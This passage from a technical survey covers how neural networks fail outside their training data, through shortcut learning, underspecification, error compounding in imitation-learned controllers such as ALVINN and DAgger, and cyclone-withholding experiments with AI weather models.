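In other cases, a network learns a different feature even though the real one would work just as well. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that networks tend to pick up features that are easy to learn, such as background or texture, instead of the object itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every camel stands in a desert, so the data do not show whether the label refers to the animal or the sand. Their theorem about linear targets no longer applies in this case because some directions are missing from the data.

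Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They also point to related findings in animal psychology and education, so the problem may not be unique to artificial networks.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that a misleading feature in the data is not the whole explanation. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data.

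In a standard epidemic model, for example, each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and remains infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%.

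To see whether large networks behave in this way, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues then tested them on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

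| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between classifiers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Strongly changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The classifiers' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. On the pixelated photographs, the range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15% to 25%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which classifiers would do better on altered ones. On ObjectNet, the classifiers had similar average accuracy, but any two gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% for ordinary photographs.

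Larger models and more data raised average accuracy but did not remove the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a bigger network first trained on about 300 million images. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy was 55.5%, and the standard deviation across copies fell to 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

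The same problem appeared in a network meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics. Ten versions of the network differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The camera test had only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

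A company that trains one network and checks it only on held-out data therefore gets one of these models without knowing which.

### A bound on the error in use

Since the behaviour of a single network is so hard to predict, theorists have looked for guarantees that hold for every rule in a class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. It covers tasks with two possible answers. Let $S$ be the conditions of training, $T$ the conditions of use, and $h$ any rule in a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the rules that a given network can represent. Then

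$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error in use, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error under training conditions, which engineers can estimate from held-out examples.

The middle term measures how much the conditions in training differ from those in use. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs in training conditions and some fraction in use. Half of $d$ is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules. Calculating $d$ requires inputs from both sets of conditions, but not the correct answers. Engineers can approximate such a distance by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, because the better it succeeds, the larger the distance.

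The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the error rates of $h^*$ on the two sets of conditions, where $h^*$ is the single rule that does best on both together.

Suppose a rule trained on daytime inputs has an error of 1% by day, and the best joint rule has an error of 1% by day and 2% at night. Wherever the two rules disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2% of daytime inputs. If half the distance is 10%, they disagree on at most 2% + 10% = 12% of night inputs. The joint rule is wrong on 2% of night inputs, so the trained rule's error at night is at most 14%. The general proof follows the same steps.

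Engineers cannot calculate $\lambda$ without the correct answers for inputs from use. In the earlier example of a country that changes its side of the road overnight, the distance is zero, and a rule for keeping left or right that made no errors before the switch is always wrong after it. Every rule's error rates before and after the switch add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 100% and the bound still holds. If the country had not switched, $\lambda$ would be zero, but the camera images would be identical. Ben-David and colleagues therefore treat a small $\lambda$ as an assumption about the task.

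The bound is also very loose for large networks. If some rule in the class can always tell day from night, half the distance can reach its maximum of 100%, and the bound then allows any error rate, even for a controller that drives well in the dark. Estimating the distance from a limited sample adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the class. Suppose a two-class network has the lane keeper's 250,000 weights, and take the number of weights as a rough measure of flexibility. With 2.6 million images from each set of conditions, the added term would be about 7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is mainly useful for identifying what a claim about new conditions has to assume.

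### Does "extrapolation" still separate cases?

All of this relies on a distinction between inputs inside and outside the data. In the usual geometric version, a network interpolates when a new input lies within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and extrapolates otherwise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this version fails for images.

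With one measurement, such as speed, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value, and most new inputs fall inside it. But when there are many measurements, nearly every new input falls outside the hull because it is extreme in some combination of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

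The same was true of real images, even when Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network's features instead of raw pixels. With 10 of the 512 features chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Since networks do well on these test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure.

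*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the hull definition and noted that, in high dimensions, performing well on new data requires extrapolation. *Over-parameterization* (2022) accepts that test images fall outside the hull, even with 64 features, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". On this view, an input's distance from the hull still matters.

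This argument shows that the hull is not a useful test for images, but the definition of an out-of-distribution input still holds. An ordinary held-out photograph is typical of the process that generated the training data, but a heavily pixelated one is not, even though both almost certainly lie outside the hull. The classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues correctly labelled 76% of the ordinary photographs and 20% of the pixelated ones. The hull remains a sensible check when the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speed or temperature.

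*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) offers a measure that depends on the network itself. It represents each input as a vector that records how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. According to its theory, predictions fail when a new input's vector points in directions that the training examples don't cover. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more directions in common.

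*Into the danger zone* (2026) gives a more favorable result for high dimensions. It proves that for certain functions of very many variables, an approximation can remain stable outside the training conditions, with an error that shrinks steadily as the approximation becomes more detailed. In one dimension, the error can shrink very fast within the data, but it shrinks much more slowly when the approximation is extended stably beyond the data. With infinitely many variables, the error shrinks slowly even within the data, so extrapolation slows it relatively little. But the method requires knowing in advance how unevenly the function depends on its variables, and nobody knows this for the relation between a camera image and the right steering command.

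## How feedback carries a controller into states it has not seen

Snow, new kinds of vehicle and a blurred camera can all give a controller unfamiliar inputs, but so can its own commands. Each steering command changes the car's position, heading and speed, which determine the next image, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. After a slightly wrong command, the camera shows the road from a place where the human driver seldom was, and the policy is more likely to err again there. The policy can therefore receive inputs outside its training distribution even on a familiar road in good weather.

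### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), a small network that steered a van from camera images. He trained the first version on artificial road images and trained later versions to copy a human driver. Because the driver stayed near the middle of the lane, the recordings contained no examples of returning from the edge.

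Pomerleau generated the missing examples by computer, shifting and rotating camera images and pairing them with corrective steering commands. NVIDIA's team did much the same for its lane-keeping system about 25 years later.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions, with no further contact with the expert or the environment. Small mistakes can grow when each action changes the inputs that follow, an effect called compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how large this effect can be.

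Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and, in the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $e$. If these mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as when a classifier labels separate photographs, the policy would make $eT$ mistakes on average.

With feedback, the calculation changes. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e$. After that, the car may be in states missing from the demonstrations, where $e$ no longer limits the policy's errors. In the worst case, all $T-t+1$ steps from the mistake onwards are bad, which gives

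$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; eT^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $eT$ is 0.1 bad steps and $eT^2$ is 10. The tighter middle expression gives about 5. At ten commands a second, 100 steps is a ten-second drive. About one such drive in ten contains a mistake, but in the worst case every step after the mistake is bad, which is half the drive on average. Doubling the length of the drive doubles $eT$ and quadruples $eT^2$.

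*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a general form of this bound. The extra cost is at most $B$ times the expected number of times the policy disagrees with the expert along the expert's own path, where $B$ is the largest total cost that can follow from any state. Setting $B = T$ gives $eT^2$ again. If each mistake instead led to only five bad steps before the car returned to the expert's path, the expected cost in the example would be about 0.5. The policy's ability to recover therefore matters as much as how often it errs. This fits the comparison at comma.ai, in which the copying policy scored best on recordings but steered worst.

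### DAgger

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's corrections in the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, sometimes sharing control with the expert in early rounds, and the engineers record every state it reaches.
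3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those states.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat the last three steps and keep the policy that performs best.

If some policy can fit the combined data well, after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies makes few errors in the states it reaches itself. The error rate $e$ is now measured on those states, so the worst case above no longer applies. The total penalty grows in proportion to $eT$, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added penalty.

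DAgger demands a lot from a human expert. A ten-minute drive at ten frames a second produces 6,000 states to label, and the expert has to come back after every round. The expert also has to choose commands without feeling their effect, so they cannot notice that a correction was too strong and ease off. Collecting the states means letting an unfinished policy act, which in a real car requires a safety driver. DAgger is much easier to use when the expert is a slow planning program, since engineers can run the program on any recorded state.

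### When a longer task need not hurt

The quadratic bound treats $e$, the error per step, as fixed while $T$ grows. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples, so $e$ may fall. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, in some settings, task length then has no harmful effect.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate rules, and engineers keep a rule that matches all of 1,000 complete demonstrations. A rule that departs from the expert somewhere on at least 1.7% of runs has at most a $0.983^{1000}$ chance of matching them all. With a million candidates, the chance that any such rule passes is less than 4%. This calculation does not depend on the number of steps in a run. If the total loss on a run is at most 1, such as for one crash, the expected loss is therefore very probably below 0.017 for runs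 of any length.

Foster and colleagues' result covers policies that assign a probability to each possible action. They train the policy with the log loss, which sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities the policy gave to the expert's actions. This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration, so training favours policies that reproduce complete runs. Developers commonly use the same loss to train language models to predict the next word.

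The argument requires a policy that can match the expert exactly, which is possible for a word or a chess move but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an expert whose action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and never changes too steeply as that number changes. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can estimate the expert's action to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case it will almost never match it exactly. Rounding all angles to a fixed set of values would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could compound.

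### Exponential growth with continuous actions

With continuous actions, the worst case is far worse than quadratic, even in systems that seem easy to control. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that are exponentially stable both without control and under the expert's control. This means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, up to a constant factor. The expert's rule is deterministic and smooth, so nearby states lead to similar actions.

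They prove that, for some families of such systems, every smooth imitator that uses only the current state does badly on at least one system in the family, even if it adds random noise of the same kind everywhere. On that system, the ratio of the error in use to the best achievable error on the demonstrations grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ over $T$ steps, until the error reaches a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds however the policy is trained, because the proof depends only on the kind of policy produced. It therefore also applies to training methods that use recorded rewards or try to infer the expert's goals, unless they interact further with the system.

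The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one particular choice of their numbers, each system has a sideways error $s$ and another quantity $r$, and the sideways error changes as follows, where $u$ is the control command:

$$\text{System 1: } s' = 1.5\,s + 0.75\,r + u \qquad\quad \text{System 2: } s' = -0.875\,s + 0.75\,r + u$$

Both systems settle if left alone. In system 1, a sideways error pushes $r$ in the opposite direction, and $r$ then pulls $s$ back towards zero. In these demonstrations $s$ is always zero, and the expert applies $u = -0.75\,r$ to keep it there. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, no matter how many the engineers collect.

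Near zero, a smooth imitator that copies this behaviour must apply roughly $u = a\,s - 0.75\,r$, where the data do not determine $a$. The terms in $r$ cancel, including the pull that had stabilised system 1. Each step then multiplies the sideways error by $1.5 + a$ in system 1 and by $a - 0.875$ in system 2. The error shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2, so no single value works for both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, the error grows by 19% a step in either system, and an error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.5 after 50 steps.

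In the full construction, the initial sideways error comes from a separate region where half of the demonstrations start. The policy has to learn a complicated curve there, and its slightly wrong estimate of the curve pushes $s$ away from zero. The expert makes no such error, so the demonstrations never show how to correct one.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that a car or a robot arm behaves like these systems. Engineers who know how their system responds to commands can avoid the problem by allowing only policies that keep it stable. If the policy and the real system are stable together, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

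Systems that do not settle on their own, such as a pole balanced on end, are harder. For some of them, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows by a factor of at least $2^T$ (again up to a limit) for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it produces. The proof requires the state to have enough separate variables, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

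### Ways around the exponential result

The proof for self-stabilising systems depends on each restriction on the imitator. A policy with memory can try a command and use the response to identify which system it is in. A policy with suitable randomness can also succeed. Suppose the error is multiplied by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, depending on an unknown sign, and the policy guesses the sign afresh each time. Half the time its command cancels the error, and otherwise the error grows by a factor of 2.2. After ten steps, an error remains in only about one run in 1,000, but it is about 2,700 times its original size.

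Diffusion policies, which are popular in robotics, also sample actions from a distribution that depends on the state. They start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Engineers usually adopt them because human experts do the same task in different ways. The theory suggests that they may also help when the expert always does the task the same way.

Behaviour cloning by a smooth policy can also work if the expert's data are spread out enough. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the expert's states vary smoothly in every direction around the usual path, as they might if random disturbances kept pushing the system. The bound on the error in use then grows only linearly with $T$, even for systems that do not settle by themselves, as long as the expert keeps them stable.

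The researchers tested several methods on a simulated version of their difficult system with four state variables, using 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the sideways error rose when the policy controlled the system. Diffusion policies did better, and they improved further when they planned and executed four or eight actions at a time. Random commands outperformed the learned policies over the longer runs because the system damped their effects. The simulation confirms that the predicted problem occurs with ordinary training, but it gives little evidence of how common such systems are, since the researchers designed this one to be difficult.

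### Committing to several actions at once

A policy that uses action chunking observes the state once, outputs a short sequence of actions, and carries them out before observing again. This helps even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains the benefit by stability. If a system settles by itself, errors shrink during each chunk because the policy is not reacting to them. If the chunk is long enough, they shrink by more than the policy's next reaction can enlarge them.

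They prove that, for systems of this kind, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short because their required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in some imagined version of the system, which need not resemble the real one.

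In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of predicted actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting more actions but using only the first had much less effect, so the benefit came from more than learning to plan ahead. The arm's low-level controller helped by moving the arm towards target positions that the policy chose, which made the combined system settle by itself.

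Chunking made performance much worse for a simulated two-legged runner that lacked such a controller. A car's position in its lane does not settle by itself either. At 20 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off the lane's direction drifts sideways about 35 centimetres every second until steering corrects it. This theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a lane keeper that outputs raw steering commands.

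### Disturbing the expert on purpose

When the system does not settle by itself, changing the policy is not enough in the worst case, so the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the expert's commands as the system carries them out. The noise pushes the system off course, and the expert responds. The recording pairs each state with the expert's intended command, without the noise.

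The noise enters through the same controls as a policy's own mistakes, so it moves the system furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest, which is where the policy most needs examples. The data can remain sparse in directions that the controls barely affect. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in use then grows at most in proportion to $T$ times the error on the training data.

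This guarantee applies to a training set in which half the runs are undisturbed. In a nonlinear system, equal pushes to the left and right do not cancel, so the disturbed runs centre on a slightly different path from the expert's normal one. A policy trained only on disturbed runs can therefore have an error that depends on the size of the noise, however well it fits its data. Including undisturbed runs removes this error and allows larger noise.

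In simulations of a runner and a humanoid, the method needed only one round of data collection and performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that adjusts the noise to match the policy's own errors. On the humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies moved badly and led the expert to label unhelpful states. For the runner, some of the noise was large, around 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the noisy commands failed badly, while those trained on the intended commands improved.

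The expert in these experiments was another trained policy, which could give a precise command in any state. People react late and inconsistently, so the method may work less well with human experts. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random noise may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation, and they leave open how much repeated rounds with an expert would add. This study and the exponential result are not independent, because Simchowitz and Pfrommer worked on both.

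### Generalisation as a property of the whole loop

In *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, Fabiani (2026) considers what happens when engineers replace one of $N$ training examples and retrain the controller. The retrained controller gives slightly different commands, which lead to different states and then to further differences in the commands. Fabiani bounds the final difference by multiplying the largest direct change in the controller's output by a factor for how much the dynamics amplify it.

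In the simplest case, each step keeps a fraction $q$ of the existing difference and adds at most $\zeta$ from the changed rule. The total then stays below

$$\zeta + q\zeta + q^2\zeta + \dots = \frac{\zeta}{1-q}$$

This is $10\,\zeta$ for $q = 0.9$ and $100\,\zeta$ for $q = 0.99$. If $q$ is 1, the difference can grow steadily with time, and if $q$ is greater than 1, it can grow exponentially. For several standard learning methods, $\zeta$ falls in proportion to $1/N$, so more data makes the rule less sensitive to any one example. But the amplification depends on the physical system and the controller together, so the same learned rule could be safe in a heavily damped machine and unsafe in a lightly damped one.

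Fabiani tried this on a simulated system with two state variables. An ordinary feedback rule kept the system stable, and a learned rule added a small correction copied from an expert. As the number of training examples $N$ grew from 25 to 1,000, both the change in the rule and the change in the final state fell roughly as $1/N$. The training examples evenly covered the region around the starting point, so the experiment did not test what happens when feedback takes a controller outside its training data. The bound applies when one training example is replaced by another from the same distribution, and it gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs.

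Fabiani also points out that good behaviour in the loop requires the error to be small in every state the running system can reach, not just on the training examples. Those states depend on the controller, so engineers cannot fully determine them before training it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a review by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), accordingly lists guarantees for imitation learning that rely on safety margins or on correcting the learned command before the system carries it out.

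### Choosing data for a controller

A varied set of demonstrations that includes corrections can be better for training a controller than the clean set curators often prefer, in which a skilled person does the task smoothly and without mistakes. If the expert never leaves the middle of the lane, even a thousand more hours of driving won't show the controller how to return to it. More demonstrations do reduce the initial error, but in the exponential worst case the number needed grows very quickly with the length of the task. If that error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, lengthening the task by 100 steps would require about 130 times as many to keep the bound the same.

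Filtering can make this worse by removing examples of recovery. NVIDIA's team kept only stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, a sensible way to exclude lane changes and turns. A similar rule that removed every swerve would also remove the driver's return to the lane. But a recording of a swerve contains the bad command that caused it as well as the good commands that corrected it, so a policy that copies the whole clip may learn to swerve. The curator needs to keep the unusual states and pair each with the right action, which DAgger, noise with clean labels, and Pomerleau's shifted images do in different ways.

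Scores on held-out demonstrations do not reliably show which of two training sets is better. A held-out set drawn from clean driving contains no recoveries, so a policy's inability to recover does not lower its score. A test set full of recoveries is harder, and a better policy may score worse on it than a weaker policy does on clean driving. To compare the training sets, engineers need to run the resulting policies, in a simulator or under supervision, and measure how far they stray from the intended path and whether they return to it.

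The best way to collect recoveries also depends on the risks. Few people would accept random steering noise at motorway speed, so a team might use it on a test track and simulate wider displacements by altering images. Altering images is safer, but as NVIDIA found, a network may learn from traces the alteration leaves behind. In all these methods, the corrections cover only the states that the noise, the alterations or the running policy produce. A policy that has learned to return to its lane from a metre away may still have no example of what to do when a fallen tree blocks that lane.

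## Experiments that withhold extreme or unusual cases from training

When a deployed controller fails on a strange input, its makers often cannot tell whether the training data contained anything similar. In a withholding experiment, researchers remove that doubt by taking every example of a known class out of the training data. They train a new model on the rest and test it on the missing class, then give the same test to a model that was trained with those examples. Both models face equally difficult cases, so the difference between their errors shows how much performance depended on the withheld examples.

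Removing examples also shrinks the training set, which could raise the error by itself. A careful experiment therefore includes a control model trained on an equally small set, made by removing other examples at random. It also repeats each training run from several random starting points, because networks that differ only in their starting point can behave differently on unusual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with image classifiers.

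Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where global records go back decades and AI models can be compared with physics-based ones. AI weather models allow a cleaner test than self-driving vehicles would, because they only make predictions and don't act.

### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in the data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. It forecasts several days ahead by repeating this step on its own output. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

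A tropical cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. The team set a limit of 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly marks the start of Category 3 in ERA5, and made five training sets.

| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, about 25% of the total |
| Random | The same number of samples, none of them with a strong cyclone |
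| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin only |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin only |

The team trained five copies of the network on each of the five training sets. Each copy took about a week to train on four graphics processors. The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which the team defined as storms with a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Each copy made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

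In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full and random sets showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on that model would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication in the forecasts that this was wrong.

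The other storms gave similar results. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day, but it slowed sharply near the limit, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, the input already contained a storm stronger than any in the tropical training data, and these models predicted that it would weaken. The models trained on the random set did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the failure.

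In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the outputs moved back towards familiar values instead of continuing the trend. This looks more like the drift that Kang and colleagues found in image networks than the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, although Sun and colleagues did not trace what happened inside the network.

The experiment left a wide gap between the training storms and the test storms. A model trained on no storms stronger than Category 2 had to forecast Category 5, whereas an ordinary training record would usually contain some storms just short of a new extreme. The experiment does not show how the error would change with a narrower gap. Sun and colleagues also tested only one network and one kind of event. They expect the result to hold for other AI weather models because these learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.

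### Equal average scores

On standard measures of global and tropical weather, the models trained without strong cyclones scored about the same as the others. They also forecast Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms, just as well. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The scores match because cyclones take up so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's error tripled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its average error would rise by only 1%. A team comparing the models by average score would have had no reason to prefer one that could forecast a Category 5 storm.

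### Transfer between oceans

Models that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better there than models that lacked them everywhere. They predicted strengthening for all the test storms in that basin, often with pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as those trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly include location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining shortfall may simply reflect fewer examples of strong cyclones, since the western Pacific supplied about half of those the team removed in the global version.

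Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so the network had been trained on such low values. But tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapor, while midlatitude storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses, so the two combine pressure and wind differently. Checking whether each variable stays within its recorded range would have missed this difference.

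The team also tested whether the models failed because they ignored physics. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the inward push of the pressure difference balances the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts from the full models and from the models trained without strong cyclones broke this balance to a similar degree. Forcing a network to respect the balance might therefore not enable it to forecast unseen storms. Giving rare examples more weight in training would not help either, because all the strong cyclones had been removed from the training data.

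### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used events that fell outside the historical record, so they did not need to retrain any models. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with versions of the first two adapted for daily use. They compared these AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves physical equations for the atmosphere.

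A record was a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month, excluding Antarctica. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the values tested was a heat record. The heat records are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

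Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had the smaller error at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The AI models also consistently forecast hot records as too cool, cold records as too warm and record winds as too weak, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old extreme. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind. The AI models tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a forecast is right.

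The test cases here are less certain to have been absent from training than those in the cyclone experiment. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the period used to define the records. Each record was also specific to a place and month, so a record temperature for January may be ordinary in the same place in April, or in a warmer place in January. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, possibly because similar events had occurred in other regions.

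### Are single forecasts a fair test?

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute that these errors show a failure to extrapolate. The AI models in that comparison were trained to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible course of the weather.

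Suppose a place has a record high of 38°C, and the next day has a 70% chance of a 34°C high and a 30% chance of a 40°C high. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 35.8°C. It will be 4.2 degrees too low if the record is broken and 1.8 degrees too high otherwise, and these errors cancel out over many such days. On the record-breaking days alone, however, the forecasts will always be too low, and the error will grow with the size of the record, even if the network has learned the probabilities perfectly.

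Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison using only events that both HRES and the adapted GraphCast had forecast as records. HRES still did better, though this left far fewer events to compare. They also shifted the forecasts up or down by various amounts and found that, for the same share of records caught, HRES produced fewer false alarms than GraphCast. The point remains in dispute, because Wessel and colleagues cite other studies that statistically corrected the forecasts and found more information about extremes in those from AI models than in those from physics-based ones.

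Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem in their own test by comparing forecasts of the same type. A probabilistic model produces many forecasts, called an ensemble, whose spread represents the uncertainty. They compared two such AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both with and without a standard statistical correction, on heat over land in 2022.

| Forecasting system | Improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble in predicting whether a heat record falls, three days ahead | Share of heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
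|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | none (the baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The improvement is in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not. The AI models' probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies. Records occurred 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble predicted, while for WeatherNext 2 the difference was about 3%.

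This is strong evidence that learned models can forecast record heat well, at least for one year and one kind of extreme. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the records again used a baseline that ended in 2017, and a network with later training data may have been trained on some of those temperatures. The argument about averages also cannot explain the cyclone result, because the same network, with the same training objective, succeeded or failed depending on whether its training data included strong storms.

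### Probabilistic models on 178 cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues compared three probabilistic AI models with the physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The models were GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. For each storm, each system produced 49 or 50 forecasts covering 15 days. The team scored how much probability each system assigned to where the storm actually went.

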